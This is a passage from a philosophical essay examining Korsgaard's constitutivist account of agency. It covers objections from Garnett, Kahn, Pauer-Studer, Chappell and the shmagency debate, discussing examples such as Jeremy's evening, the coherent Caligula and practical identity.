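She might say instead that a person who identifies with a higher-order desire has stopped reflecting too soon. If the woman reflected further, she would notice that her wish to be moved by loyalty is also just something she finds in herself, and she would have to ask whether to endorse it. Garnett accepts that the woman could always do this, but points out that she could do it to a principle as well. She could come to see her respect for promises as just another force at work in her. She would then need a further principle to decide whether to act on it, and she could step back from that one too. If this regress prevents people from identifying with desires, it also prevents them from identifying with principles.

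Korsgaard considers the regress in the introduction to *The Constitution of Agency*, her 2008 collection of papers. She answers that it needn't arise if some principles are constitutive of the activity of reasoning. A constitutive standard is one that a thing must meet to some degree to be the kind of thing it is. A house, for example, must give shelter, so someone building a house doesn't need a further reason to make it give shelter. Similarly, if willing universally is part of what it is to act, someone trying to act doesn't need a further reason to will universally.

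Garnett grants that this may be correct, but he doesn't think Korsgaard can use it here. Her argument against particularistic willing was supposed to show that willing universally is constitutive of action. If the argument has to assume this to stop the regress, it is circular.

I think the circle is avoidable, though avoiding it doesn't help as much as she needs. A person who questions a principle looks for considerations for or against it, and any consideration that counts in this case also counts in similar ones. The person can step back from any particular principle, but it is harder to see how they could step back from having principles altogether and still be deliberating. So perhaps the regress stops at the bare requirement to have some law. But that requirement doesn't settle whether the woman should stay or go. Her respect for promises settles it, and she can step back from that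 as easily as from a desire.

Garnett says that in practice most people escape Hamlet's fate by breaking off their reflection when circumstances press them. They then act on whatever they identify with and haven't yet stepped back from. He concludes that, if so, principles and incentives don't differ in any relevant way. But a principle still covers more than one occasion, even if it is no safer from doubt than a desire. Korsgaard's argument then has to depend on this generality alone, which leaves the question of why a person couldn't identify with something that isn't general.

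### The mother who cannot give up her child

Garnett takes his example from Frankfurt. A mother who is torn about whether to give up her child for adoption concludes that there are better reasons for doing so. When the time comes to sign the papers, she hasn't changed her mind about the reasons, but she "simply cannot bring herself to give her child away", and she sides with her desire to keep the child. On Garnett's reading, she acts on an inclination, and she supports it only with a further inclination to act on that one. But the decision expresses her character as deeply as any decision could, so it would be strange to say that nobody made it.

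Korsgaard considers a possible reply in a footnote in her 2009 book. A particularistic willer might try to distinguish himself from his incentives by saying of each in turn, "I am the one who acts on that incentive". Since he can't regard the incentive as an instance of a kind, he can't name it and has to point to it mentally. Korsgaard thinks that "that incentive" could only mean the one he is acting on now. He would then be thinking only that he acts on whichever incentive he is acting on. This is true of anyone who acts on anything, so it doesn't distinguish him from his incentives.

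The reply works against someone who can't describe his incentives at all, but the mother can describe hers. She knows that a desire to keep her child moves her, and that other mothers have similar desires. Garnett compares her to a child who wants his blanket. The child knows that it is a blanket and that there are others, but he wants only this one and wouldn't accept an exact duplicate. Similarly, the mother can want this desire to move her now without wanting similar desires to move other mothers, or to move her if she had another child. As Garnett puts it, someone who wills only particular things does not have to think only of particular things. If this is right, Korsgaard hasn't shown that a particularistic willer can identify only with incentives that she cannot describe.

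Korsgaard has a better reply, though she would have to give up the footnote's claim that the thought is empty. She could say that the mother does have a maxim, something like "I will keep my child when I cannot bear to part with him". The maxim need not apply to all mothers, since a law in the thin sense may cover only her own life, and she need not have formulated it. If she were back in exactly the same situation, with the same child and the same feelings, and she signed the papers, we would want to know what had changed.

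We would want an answer, but I doubt that the lack of one would show that she hadn't acted. Some choices are so close that a person could make them differently on another day without any relevant difference in her situation. Someone who has chosen between two careers may think that the reasons were evenly balanced and that she was free to choose the other. If she is an agent, then agency doesn't require a commitment about similar occasions. Korsgaard could find a universal principle here too, such as "when the reasons are balanced, choose either". But if every choice that looks particular falls under some principle this permissive, the argument applies generally only because almost any choice would meet its requirement.

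The mother's case also raises a difficulty that finding a maxim for her doesn't remove. She had weighed the reasons and formed a general view about what she ought to do, and she acted against it. If a person's principles determine where she stands, the mother should stand on the side of the adoption, and the desire that stopped her from signing should look like a force that defeated her. Frankfurt's description suggests instead that she stood on the side of the desire. Korsgaard can say that the mother identified with a different principle at the last moment, but then that principle was hers because she identified with it, not because of its place in her reasoning. Garnett says something very close to this about desires.

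### A law that nobody can break

Samuel Kahn raises a different doubt in *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*. Even if every agent wills universally, this may not give anyone a standard to meet.

He begins with what Korsgaard calls the argument from spontaneity, which starts from the idea that people have to choose as if they were free. In Korsgaard's example, an electronic device in someone's brain determines her thoughts for a day. She decides to spend the morning working, then realises that the device must have made her decide this. She rebels and decides to go shopping, then realises that the device must have caused that too. Trying to outguess it can only stop her from deciding anything. To do anything at all, she must ignore the device and make up her mind as if she were free.

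The argument's next premise is that choosing freely means acting on one's own principles. We can ask why a free person adopted a given principle. If she adopted it at random, it isn't really hers. If she adopted it because of a deeper principle, we can ask the same question about that one. Korsgaard thinks only the requirement to will universal laws can end this regress, because its only content is that a free person must choose a law. A free will doesn't need to adopt this requirement, because the requirement is already its principle.

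Kahn objects that the argument proves too much. If people are free, they already will all their maxims as universal laws, so they can't fail to meet the requirement. If they aren't free, they never will their maxims in this way and can hardly be blamed for it. Either way, the requirement doesn't guide them. He thinks Korsgaard comes close to admitting this in her passage about the wanton and the egoist, which implies that both already follow the categorical imperative. He adds that the argument against particularistic willing doesn't help, because it concerns a different issue.

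His example is Harriet Smith in Jane Austen's *Emma*. Korsgaard herself cites Harriet as someone without autonomy, because Harriet lets Emma Woodhouse guide her and has no principles of her own. But "do as Emma advises" is a general policy. If following one's strongest desire is enough for a law, it is hard to see why following a friend's advice would not be.

Korsgaard has another argument that might have provided the missing content, which she calls the regress argument. This regress concerns what makes things good, not stepping back from principles. A desired object is good only because someone wants it, and satisfying the want is good only if it contributes to that person's happiness. Her happiness is good only if she has a good will. Korsgaard concludes that rational choice is the source of all other value, and that we must therefore value the power of rational choice wherever we find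 it.

Kahn replies with the example of ordering a pizza for dinner. This is fully rational only if certain conditions hold, such as that he is hungry and that nobody has stolen the ingredients. The same conditions make the pizza good, so we could just as well say that the pizza's goodness makes the choice rational, rather than the reverse. Korsgaard might resist this, since two things can depend on the same conditions while one of them still explains the other. Kahn's further point is harder to answer. Even if rational choice confers value, only choosing correctly confers it, not merely having the power to choose, and the argument leaves open what choosing correctly is. Someone could accept every step and still believe that a good will is one that obeys God, or one that obeys Emma Woodhouse.

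### Korsgaard's restatement of 2024

In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) returns to the foundation of the categorical imperative without using the term "particularistic willing". She compares the categorical imperative with the hypothetical imperative, the principle that a person who wills an end must take the means to it. Kant thought the hypothetical imperative was easy to explain and the categorical imperative needed a special proof. Korsgaard thinks he was wrong to treat them differently.

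Her example is exercise as a means to health. Kant seems to have thought that the hypothetical imperative applies to a person because she desires health. But a person may desire health without setting out to achieve it, and then the imperative gives her no reason to exercise. She may also have a duty to stay healthy, which would give her a reason to exercise whether or not she desired health. So the imperative depends on willing the end. To will an end is to set oneself to cause it, and causing it requires using some means.

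Korsgaard derives the categorical imperative from the same idea. If acting means causing something oneself, the effect of a person's act has to be hers, and it is hers only if she acts on a principle that she herself takes as her law. She must therefore meet the hypothetical imperative to be effective and the categorical imperative for the effect to be her own. Both requirements are constitutive of action, so someone who accepts that agents must take the means to their ends has no special reason to be suspicious of the categorical imperative.

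The comparison is helpful, but the two cases don't seem quite parallel to me. Someone who sets out to be healthy and does nothing about it has failed at what she set out to do, but someone who decides to stay with her friend on this occasion only, and stays, hasn't. Frankfurt's mother is also effective, since she keeps her child. Korsgaard would still need the step about identifying with a principle to show that the result isn't the mother's own, and the comparison with means and ends doesn't provide it.

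The 2024 paper does agree with Kahn about how much the thin requirement leaves open. Korsgaard says that all rational agents are autonomous in a formal sense, because everything they do, good or bad, is governed by a law they have chosen or at least allowed. She adds that Kant still needed to prove the connection between autonomy and morality by showing that the principles a person ought to take as laws are the ones she would take as laws for anyone in her circumstances. On his later view, a principle that puts self-love before morality cannot really be autonomous, so anyone who chooses it must be partly under some outside influence. Someone could then act without being fully autonomous. But without the missing proof, an egoist with a settled policy is as autonomous as anyone else, and so is the gambler who does whatever he most wants.

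## How a person's parts can produce an act of the whole person

The gambler who does whatever he most wants has a principle of choice, so on Korsgaard's argument his acts are his own. But she still thinks something is wrong with how he is unified. To explain the problem, she draws on Plato's account of how a desire becomes an act.

### Combat and constitution

Hume complained that philosophers and ordinary people always talk about a combat between reason and passion, and call a person virtuous when reason wins. Korsgaard calls this the combat model. In this model, reason and passion are two forces of the same kind, and the stronger one moves the body. Hume answered that reason isn't a force, so there is no combat. Korsgaard thinks he should have objected to the model itself.

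If a person's acts are simply the result of a fight between reason and passion, they are no different from her blushes and twitches, which also result from forces inside her. If she instead chooses between reason and passion, she must be something other than either of them, and it is unclear on what basis she chooses. The philosophers Hume had in mind imagined her comparing the two and finding reason reliable and passion blind and fickle. But comparing merits is already reasoning, and if she has sided with reason before she starts, it is a mystery how anyone ever chooses passion.

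Korsgaard prefers what she calls the constitutional model. In the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates compare the soul to a city with three classes. The rulers make laws and policy, the auxiliaries serve as soldiers and police, and the farmers, craftsmen and merchants supply what the city needs. The matching parts of the soul are reason, spirit (the source of anger and indignation) and appetite. Socrates uses cases of inner conflict to argue that these parts are distinct. A thirsty man may refuse a drink because he judges that it will harm him, and Socrates infers that one part of him wants to drink while another forbids it. Leontius, disgusted by his own desire to look at corpses, curses his eyes, and Socrates concludes that anger is also distinct from appetite.

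Socrates thinks that even when a thirsty person simply drinks, the soul assents to the appetite as if answering a question. Korsgaard finds this more revealing than cases of inner conflict, and concludes that a deliberate act has three stages. Appetite makes a proposal, reason accepts or rejects it, and spirit carries out the decision despite pleasure, pain or fear. A city also acts in three stages, for example when its people ask for roads, its rulers agree, and its officials have them built.

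A constitution assigns these jobs, and so determines which acts belong to the city. If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has not gone to war unless he is a soldier acting on the rulers' orders. In Garnett's modern example, a Canadian pundit who demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology speaks only for himself, but when the foreign minister makes the same demand, Canada makes it. Korsgaard uses this idea to explain Plato's strange definition of justice as doing one's own work and not meddling in anyone else's. A president who starts a war without the legislature's required consent has taken over someone else's part in a common decision, and so has a citizen who votes twice.

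Korsgaard finds the same model in Kant. An inclination proposes that a person do some act for the sake of a pleasant end. If pleasure were already a law for her, she would act at once. But nothing is a law for her unless she makes it one, so she has to legislate by deciding whether she can will the proposed maxim as a law.

On this model, when reason overrules a desire, the act belongs to the person because her constitution gives reason the authority to decide. She doesn't have to be identical with her reason. Korsgaard admits that the model fits the later books of the *Republic* less well. There Plato compares the soul to a many-headed beast, a lion and a human being joined together, and he seems to want people to identify with the human being, who stands for reason. On that view reason and desire would still be in combat, and the person would merely have sided with reason.

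The woman with the job offer shows the difference between the models. Her ambition proposes that she go, and her affection for her friend proposes that she stay. In case one, she decides between the proposals by her principle about promises. In case three, the stronger desire simply moves her, so the combat model describes her accurately. Korsgaard would expect this, since she thinks the combat model portrays a soul in ruins.

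But the comparison with a city is limited, because rulers and soldiers are already agents who can read a constitution and decide to obey it, while reason and appetite can't. The comparison may explain why a decision counts as the whole person's once she has made it, but it can't explain how something whose parts don't make decisions can make one.

### How can anyone act badly?

Early in the *Republic*, Socrates tells Thrasymachus, who admires successful tyrants, that a gang of thieves could never carry out a robbery if they kept cheating each other. He says injustice has the same effect inside one soul, so completely unjust people can't achieve anything. His listeners are unconvinced, and most readers will be too, because unjust people often seem to achieve things.

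Korsgaard thinks the constitutional model leads to an even stranger conclusion, that an unjust person can't act at all. On this model, an act belongs to a person only when it comes from her constitution, and injustice is the breakdown of that constitution. Kant's readers have long noticed a similar difficulty in the *Groundwork*, where he seems to say that only someone who follows the moral law acts freely, and that inclinations merely cause what everyone else does. If so, it is hard to see how we could blame anybody. The problem of bad action is that if acting on the right principle is what makes something an act, there seem to be no bad acts.

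Korsgaard regards the difficulty as the main reason to accept both theories. It arises because they make moral standards constitutive, and she thinks only constitutive standards can answer someone who asks why he should care about them. A builder whose house will block the neighbours' view of a lake can ignore their complaints, but he can't dismiss the need for shelter in the same way. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, though, and a bad builder is doing the same thing as a good one, but doing it badly. Korsgaard says the same about people who act unjustly.

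This reply works only if the standard can be met to different degrees. Garnett doubts that it can, because Korsgaard's argument against particularistic willing allows nothing between having a principle of choice and being a heap of impulses.

Korsgaard again answers by comparing the person to a city. A state can fall well short of perfect justice without being in civil war. If its legislature follows every procedure and passes an unjust law, the law is still the state's own act. A person can likewise govern herself by the wrong law. Korsgaard finds this view in Kant's later book on religion, where a bad person has adopted a principle of self-love that ranks his inclinations above morality, rather than being pushed around by his desires. But Kant says little about the different forms this can take, and much less than Plato does.

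### Four bad constitutions

Plato's best constitution is aristocracy, the rule of the best, in which reason governs for the good of the whole soul. He then describes four others, each worse than the last.

The honour-loving, or timocratic, person loves the outward beauty of goodness almost as if it were goodness itself. He does well until the right course looks dishonourable. Korsgaard imagines him fighting for his city when surrender has become the best thing for it. He may be so attached to the glory of fighting on that he can't surrender, even though he was fighting for the city's good.

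The money-loving, or oligarchic, person is cautious and thrifty. He satisfies the desires that are necessary or profitable. The rest are expensive, so he suppresses them, but they don't go away. Socrates says he is in a way two people, and Korsgaard compares him to a city in which the rich rule over a resentful working class. A strong enough temptation could stir up the suppressed desires and make him lose control of himself.

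The democratic person treats all his desires as equal and acts on each in turn, as if he were drawing lots. He governs himself only in a minimal sense, and his life makes sense as a whole only if his desires happen to be compatible.

In the tyrannical person, a single erotic obsession controls the rest of his soul. Korsgaard concedes that the tyrant's fault can't be the same as the others', because his soul is unified. She suggests that he is like a psychotic who can organise his whole life around a delusion but loses touch with reality. She calls this only a sketch.

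Korsgaard argues that nobody can really choose to be a money-lover, even though he would save money and remain one agent most of the time. He would be committing himself to being one agent on the condition that certain temptations never arise. If they arose and he stopped being one agent, nobody would be left who had kept the commitment, and if he unexpectedly resisted them, he would apparently have broken it. She contrasts him with a just man who intends to keep a secret whatever happens but fails under torture. That man could not have committed himself in advance to being just except under torture.

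But the money-lover can use the same defence. He may commit himself to prudence unconditionally and merely predict that some temptations will be too strong for him. That prediction is a belief about his own weakness, not a condition on his commitment. To treat him differently from the tortured man, Korsgaard has to show that his own principle makes him lose his unity. Suppressing desires may have this effect, but that is a psychological claim about misers and doesn't follow from what a commitment is. She notes that several people have made a similar objection on behalf of the modern rational egoist, who tries to satisfy his own interests as fully as possible, and she leaves a full answer to another paper.

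### Jeremy's evening

Korsgaard's example of a democratic soul is Jeremy, a college student who sits down one evening to study for an exam. He feels restless, so he goes out for a walk. He passes a bookshop and goes in to look at a book whose title attracts him. Before he finds it, he runs into his friend Neil, who invites him to the bar next door, and he agrees to have one beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, and he leaves before the beer arrives. At home his head hurts too much to study. He has barely walked, and he has not studied, looked at the book or drunk the beer.

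Each impulse Jeremy followed led him to do something that defeated the previous impulse. Korsgaard accepts that this was an accident, and that another student who followed his impulses in the same way might have had a lovely evening and come home refreshed. But she objects that the good evening would have been an accident too. Jeremy has no way of shaping his desires so that they don't undermine each other.

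Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, describes acting on every passing whim as particularistic willing and gives Jeremy as an example. This can't be quite right, since Jeremy, like the gambler, has a general policy of doing what he most wants. Garnett argues that Jeremy follows this principle all evening. He also takes the means to his ends. He aimed to study only because he wanted that most, so when he wanted fresh air more, he gave up that end and took the means to another. If a principle is enough to make someone one agent, Jeremy is one agent, and so is the woman in case two.

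Garnett argues that Korsgaard has moved from one kind of unity to another without saying so. Jeremy has procedural unity, a settled way of deciding that lets one part speak for the whole. He lacks substantive unity, which requires ends and commitments that fit together and don't defeat one another. Korsgaard's argument about particularistic willing was about whether a person has a constitution at all, while her discussion of Plato's bad constitutions is about how good a constitution is. She therefore needs a new argument to show that substantive unity is also a constitutive standard of agency. Without one, some agents may just be better integrated than others, as some are more agile or imaginative.

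Even if everything needs unity of some kind, a thing isn't defective just because it lacks a particular kind. Garnett's counterexamples are the architect Frank Gehry's house in Santa Monica, whose parts clash by design, and republican constitutions, which deliberately divide power between institutions. Nobody would infer from this disunity that they are defective, although each needs unity of some other kind.

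Korsgaard's discussion of political procedures seems to support Garnett here. She argues that a jury's acquittal stands even if new evidence shows that the defendant was guilty, and that the winner of an election holds the office even if a rival would have been better at it. These results have authority because the procedure produced them, not because they are good, and people need such procedures to act together at all. By the same reasoning, Jeremy's walk is fully his own act, however badly it fits with the exam. This reasoning answers the problem of bad action well, because it explains how someone can be the author of a foolish or wicked act, but it gives us no reason to think that he is any less the author of such an act.

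Garnett also tells the story with a better-organised Jeremy. The book is now a rare edition he has long wanted to give his father, and Neil is someone he hopes to win over. Jeremy goes for a walk to help him concentrate. When he sees the book, he thinks it over and decides that the chance to get it is worth delaying his studies. When Neil invites him for a drink, he decides to risk losing the book because refusing might hurt his chances with Neil. Then he gets the headache and goes home, having achieved nothing. Garnett sees nothing in Korsgaard's account that would protect a just person from such an evening, so failing to get things done can't be what makes the original Jeremy disunified.

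Korsgaard could answer that the two Jeremys would differ on most other evenings. The better-organised one considers how each new desire affects his existing projects, so he would usually avoid defeating them. The original Jeremy never considers this, so whether he defeats his projects is always a matter of luck. On this view, a person is unified to the extent that her ends would hold together across a wide range of circumstances, whatever happens tonight. This kind of unity comes in degrees, as Korsgaard's account requires, and it is worth having. However, it has no obvious connection with justice, because a ruthless person with one overriding purpose could have a great deal of it.

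### Tyrants and coherent villains

As Garnett describes him, the tyrant pursues power and lets nothing divert him. The aristocratic soul holds her ends less firmly and will reconsider them when circumstances change. If she learned that keeping a promise would destroy the world, she would presumably break it. Yet the tyrant ranks below even Jeremy in Plato's order, when he should rank near the top if steady ends were the measure of unity.

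*Morality as consistency in living* (Gibbard 1999) sharpens the difficulty with the example of a coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor who wants above all to make other people suffer and whose aims are entirely consistent. He could plan for years, control his temper when losing it would spoil a plan, and accept that anyone with his aims would have the same reason to be cruel. Korsgaard's comparison with a psychotic doesn't fit him, because he needs accurate beliefs about the world, and especially about what hurts other people, to succeed in making them suffer.

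To show that this Caligula is disunified, Korsgaard would have to show that his reasons are defective in a way he can't avoid. In her 2009 book she argues that reasons must be public, meaning that one person's reasons can have force for another. If so, Caligula can't treat his victims' reasons as irrelevant to his own. But part of her support for this claim comes from the need for unity over time, and her main example there is a Russian nobleman who expects his values to change, whereas Caligula expects to be just as cruel at sixty.

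Chappell defends Korsgaard by arguing that few real people are both very wicked and very effective. Shakespeare's Richard III and Vito Corleone in *The Godfather* are frighteningly effective, but they are fictional. Hitler got up at ten, ranted at his generals and slept in the afternoon, and Himmler spent as much time as he could designing uniforms and medals. These examples are weak evidence for a general link between wickedness and ineffectiveness. Chappell grants that the description of Hitler fits his later years and that he may have been more effective in the 1930s. Sleeping late also doesn't show that a man's aims conflict. Chappell attributes the worst events in history to efficient, honest people following the orders of wicked and ineffectual ones. If so, a wicked man with efficient subordinates can achieve his aims without being efficient himself.

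Chappell also sees a gap between unity and morality in the less extreme case of the painter Paul Gauguin. If Gauguin leaves his family to paint in Tahiti, his life may become more unified even though he treats his wife and children badly. If he stays, he may do right by them but remain divided. On Chappell's reading, *Self-Constitution* offers him some guidance, since he must decide whether his marriage vow still expresses who he is, but Chappell points out that this sounds at least as much like existentialism as like Kant. *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls* concludes more harshly that Korsgaard can't account for evil people and that anyone who makes self-constitution the key to agency should abandon her Platonic and Kantian claims.

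Korsgaard doesn't claim to derive morality in the paper where she sets out the two models. She divides the argument into three steps: an act must have an author, an act with an author must meet a formal requirement such as universality, and ordinary moral duties follow from that requirement. She defends only the first two. Caligula can accept both and go on acting as he does, so he isn't a counterexample to them. But her claim that good acts unify people better than bad ones depends on the third step, at least if "good" has its usual meaning.

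### Breaking a rule and leaving the game

Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, proposes keeping much of Korsgaard's Kantian ethics but dropping the claim that bad people are defective agents. She thinks people often plan evil carefully, and that those who do may be well unified. She also finds a contradiction in Korsgaard's position. Korsgaard justifies morality by claiming that the law of a free will is the categorical imperative, but explains bad action by claiming that a free person can choose some other law.

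Korsgaard can avoid the contradiction by appealing to her distinction between the thin categorical imperative and the moral law, since a policy of self-love can satisfy the first while violating the second. But then the thin imperative no longer gives Caligula any reason to stop.

Pauer-Studer begins her repair by distinguishing constitutive rules, which define a practice, from regulative rules, which govern what people do within it. Some rules do both. If a chess player moves a pawn sideways by mistake, her opponent corrects her and the game continues. If she keeps doing it, he will eventually conclude that she has stopped playing chess. Likewise, a basketball player remains one after committing a foul, but not if he rejects the rules of basketball altogether.

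Pauer-Studer applies the distinction to Kant's statements of the categorical imperative. Kant describes a "realm of ends", a community of rational beings who live under common laws and respect each other's ends. She takes the requirement to act as a member of such a community as the constitutive principle of morality. The members are guided by two more familiar tests, which are to ask whether everyone could act on one's maxim and never to treat people merely as means. A member who lies to get out of a dinner fails a test but is still a member. If he rejects the whole practice, he may lose his identity as a moral agent, though he is still an agent.

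On this account, Caligula acts and acts badly, and neither fact is puzzling. Pauer-Studer gives up the hope of showing that he must be moral because he is an agent. Instead, she offers him a reason to be moral. People's actions affect one another, so without common rules each person would be at the mercy of others' arbitrary wills. Everyone therefore has reason to accept principles that secure respect for all. She says that this reason is not merely self-interest, and that no one with a reasonable point of view could reject it.

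Pauer-Studer thinks her approach also deals better than Korsgaard's with G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. Korsgaard accepted that the code gives him real obligations, but added that he would abandon it if he reflected far enough on the value of his own humanity. Pauer-Studer objects that the authority of morality can't depend on how much the Mafioso reflects.

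Pauer-Studer's reason will seem less pressing to an emperor whom nobody dares to oppose than to most people. He isn't at anyone's mercy, so her argument to him rests entirely on the claim that it would be unreasonable of him to refuse, and he may not mind being unreasonable in that sense. She accepts that no argument can make a commitment to morality inevitable. Her proposal also doesn't solve Jeremy's problem, since his trouble that evening wasn't that he broke a moral rule.

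### Why be an agent?

David Enoch raised a more general objection in 2006. He asks why anyone should care about acting, even if Korsgaard is right that nobody can act without trying to make herself a unified agent. He imagines a "shmagent", a being that is very similar to an agent but doesn't aim to make itself a unified agent. When a philosopher tells it that it therefore can't be an agent, it replies, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent" (quoted in Ferrero 2009, *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*).

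The objection relies on a comparison with games. The rules of chess bind only people who have some reason to play, and the rules themselves can't supply that reason. If agency is like chess, its standards bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and that reason has to come from something other than those standards.

Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, it includes every other activity, because people act intentionally whether they play chess, take up the violin or give up both. Second, no one can suspend it while considering whether to continue. A chess player can stop playing to think about whether to go on, but thinking about whether to go on being an agent involves weighing reasons, which is something agents do. A shmagent that argues with philosophers is therefore already engaged in the activity it claims not to care about.

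Ferrero allows that people can leave agency. They fall asleep and die, and someone may even decide to end her life. But while she is deciding, she is still looking for a good enough reason, and if she decides to go ahead, she has to choose a means and carry it out. Ferrero also allows that something could be truly indifferent to reasons, but it wouldn't challenge Korsgaard, because it wouldn't be asking for a reason.

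In *New Shmagency Worries*, Leffler (2019) agrees that becoming a shmagent would be self-defeating for an agent, but argues that this reply doesn't address shmagents that are already outside agency and considering whether to become agents. Ferrero would presumably say that anything able to consider the question is already an agent. Their disagreement is then about whether a being could weigh its options without having the particular features from which philosophers like Korsgaard derive their norms. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

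How much Ferrero's reply helps Korsgaard depends on what he means by agency, which he defines as the capacity to guide one's conduct by reasons and to ask for and give them. Jeremy, the money-lover and Caligula all have this capacity. Ferrero deliberately leaves open whether any substantive norms follow from it. So even if nobody can step outside agency in his sense, Jeremy can ask from within it why he should make his desires fit together. A friend could tell him that he is going to fail his exam, which is a good reason for him to change if passing still matters to him tomorrow. But this is an ordinary reason, and it doesn't depend on any claim that he would otherwise not be an agent.

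## Practical identity and integrity

Jeremy, the student who kept dropping one impulse for another, had a way of choosing but no settled view about which of his desires mattered. Korsgaard thinks most people have such a view because they see themselves as parents, friends, doctors or believers, and being one of these involves caring about some things more than others. She calls these self-conceptions practical identities. She uses them to explain how a person with many incentives comes to have reasons, and why ignoring those reasons can threaten that person's unity.

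### How an incentive becomes a reason

In her 1992 Tanner Lectures, Korsgaard starts by contrasting people with other animals. An animal attends only to the world, so its desire is already its will. A person can also attend to the desire itself, and once she does, it no longer moves her automatically. She has to ask whether it is a reason to act. Korsgaard thinks that calling the desire a reason means it has passed this examination, so the word "reason" refers to "a kind of reflective success".

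The standard for passing comes from a practical identity, which Korsgaard defines as "a description under which you value yourself". It makes a person's life and actions seem worthwhile to her, so it is more than a fact about her. A man who has a child but doesn't value being a father lacks fatherhood as a practical identity. Most people have a jumble of these identities, including some they choose, such as a profession, and some they are born into, such as being somebody's daughter.

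Moland (2008), in *Commitments of a Divided Self*, gives the example of a teacher who wants to fail a student because he annoys her. She notices the impulse and asks whether someone who values herself as a teacher could will, as a law, the maxim of failing annoying students. She couldn't, because marking fairly is part of what she values in being a teacher. She therefore has no reason to fail him and an obligation not to. If her impulse had been to spend an hour explaining the essay he had misunderstood, she could have willed the corresponding maxim, and the impulse would have become a reason.

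The teacher may still fail him. Korsgaard explains this with Joseph Butler's distinction between power and authority. The teacher's conclusion lacks the power to stop her but keeps its authority over her, as she shows if she feels guilty afterwards.

Korsgaard connects practical identity with integrity. The word "integrity" originally meant oneness, but people now use it to mean living up to one's own standards. She thinks the two meanings belong together because living up to one's standards is what makes one a single person. If a person violates the identities most important to her, she can no longer think of herself under the description that made her life seem worth living. Korsgaard calls this being "for all practical purposes dead or worse than dead", and she thinks the obligations that protect such identities are unconditional.

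Korsgaard gives practical identity a larger role in *Self-Constitution*. According to González (2018), in *«Identidad práctica» y moralidad según Korsgaard*, the earlier book uses the idea to make Kant's account of moral obligation plausible, while the later one uses it to explain how a person becomes a subject at all. Acting helps form an identity as well as expressing one that already exists. The teacher makes herself a fair teacher by marking fairly, and next year she will have reasons that she would not otherwise have had. She must also unite her roles in a single identity, a part of self-constitution that *Backsliding and Bad Faith* emphasises.

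This seems paradoxical, since a person apparently has to exist before she can make herself into anything. Korsgaard answers that living things make themselves all the time. An animal that eats and repairs its tissues is making itself into the animal it already is, and no finished animal had to exist first.

González discusses Steven Crowell's objection that Korsgaard relies too much on reflection, since people usually act without consulting any idea of who they are. González replies that an identity formed through action affects what people do later, even if they are never fully aware of it. This reply defends Korsgaard's 2009 account better than it defends her lectures, where a desire becomes a reason only when someone steps back and examines it.

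### A doctor who is also a parent

Suppose a doctor has promised her son that she will be at his first concert at seven. At six, a patient she has treated for years wakes from surgery, frightened, and asks her to stay. A competent colleague is on duty, so the patient will be safe either way. As a parent, the doctor can will the maxim of leaving to keep her word to her son, and as a doctor she can will the maxim of staying to comfort a frightened patient. Both impulses pass the test, so she has two reasons but can act on only one.

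She might rank the two identities. If her rule is that family promises come before non-urgent work, she goes to the concert. The rule gives her procedural unity, but Korsgaard says little about where the rule should come from. O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, considers a reply on Korsgaard's behalf that divides identities into those that morality requires, those it forbids and those it merely permits. Morality might require the doctor not to abandon a patient in danger, but it doesn't settle whether comfort or a concert comes first. Beyond morality, she is required only to be consistent. O'Shea concludes that this leaves too much of life to whatever people happen to prefer.

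Korsgaard expressly postponed the question of how to settle conflicts, so this is a gap in her theory rather than a contradiction, but it is an important one for an account of unity. If the doctor's son asks her why he came first, she will probably mention how much the concert meant to him and how well the colleague would look after the patient. These are facts about other people, and her endorsement of a ranking adds little to them.

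She could instead revise one of the roles. She might share her patients with two colleagues whom they all know, and decide that being a good doctor doesn't require being there in person whenever someone is afraid. This goes further than ranking, because her commitments would fit together better and leave her fewer conflicts to settle. But she can't revise the role however she likes. Brown, in *Kantian Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Identities*, recalls Aristotle's remark that a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to cure. She can change her hours, but if she decided that curing people was optional, she would no longer be practising medicine.

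Or she might give up medicine. Moland argues that Korsgaard can't explain this decision. People leave medicine because of long hours, family needs or changes in the health system, all of which are accidents of circumstance. If the reflecting self is independent of them, they can't affect its choice. The objection would be decisive if Korsgaard believed in a separate reflecting self, and some of her language in the 1996 book encourages that reading. But in the lectures she says only that deliberating is *as if* there were something over and above one's desires. The woman who reflects on her career is the same woman who is tired and has a son, so she can take both facts into account.

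Finally, she might keep both identities as they are and act against one. If she missed a single concert, she would feel some regret and owe her son an apology. If she missed nearly all of them, she could hardly go on thinking of herself as a parent who was there for him. In a passage Moland quotes from the 1996 book, Korsgaard writes that someone who stays committed to a role but doesn't meet its obligations fails as a human being as well as in the role. Someone who fails in all her roles will eventually lose her sense of herself as a person with any reason to act. So integrity can be lost by degrees, and the doctor can lose a good deal of it while remaining one agent.

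### From particular roles to humanity

Korsgaard admits that her argument so far leaves open which identities a person should have. She says that societies have understood identity differently, as the soul in the eyes of God where people thought in terms of sin, and as reputation in a small social world where they thought in terms of dishonour. To reach obligations that bind everyone, she needs an identity that nobody can reject.

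She argues that people already have one. People are reflective, so they can't act without reasons, and they get their reasons from their practical identities. They can give up any particular role, such as being a doctor or a parent, but if they gave up all their roles they would have no reason to do anything. Their need for some identity therefore comes from being reflective animals, which they can't give up, rather than from any particular role. When they treat any role as a source of reasons, they treat this need as important, and so they must value their own humanity.

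Korsgaard applies the argument to communitarians, who criticise liberals for ignoring people's ties to particular families and traditions. A communitarian who says that life is meaningless without such ties is speaking as more than a member of his own village, because he is making a claim about what human beings need and thinks it matters that they get it.

If the argument works, it gives a person's roles a common basis. Being a doctor and being a parent are both ways of being human, and she can judge each role by asking whether a being who values humanity could accept it. She would have to give up a role that required contempt for human beings. But valuing humanity isn't enough to settle her choice between the patient and the concert. Korsgaard says in a footnote that the more fundamental laws need not always override the others, and that her view leaves room for conflict. Moland adds that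 the capacity to reflect is the same in everyone, so it is hard to see why it should be more truly *me* than the life I actually lead.

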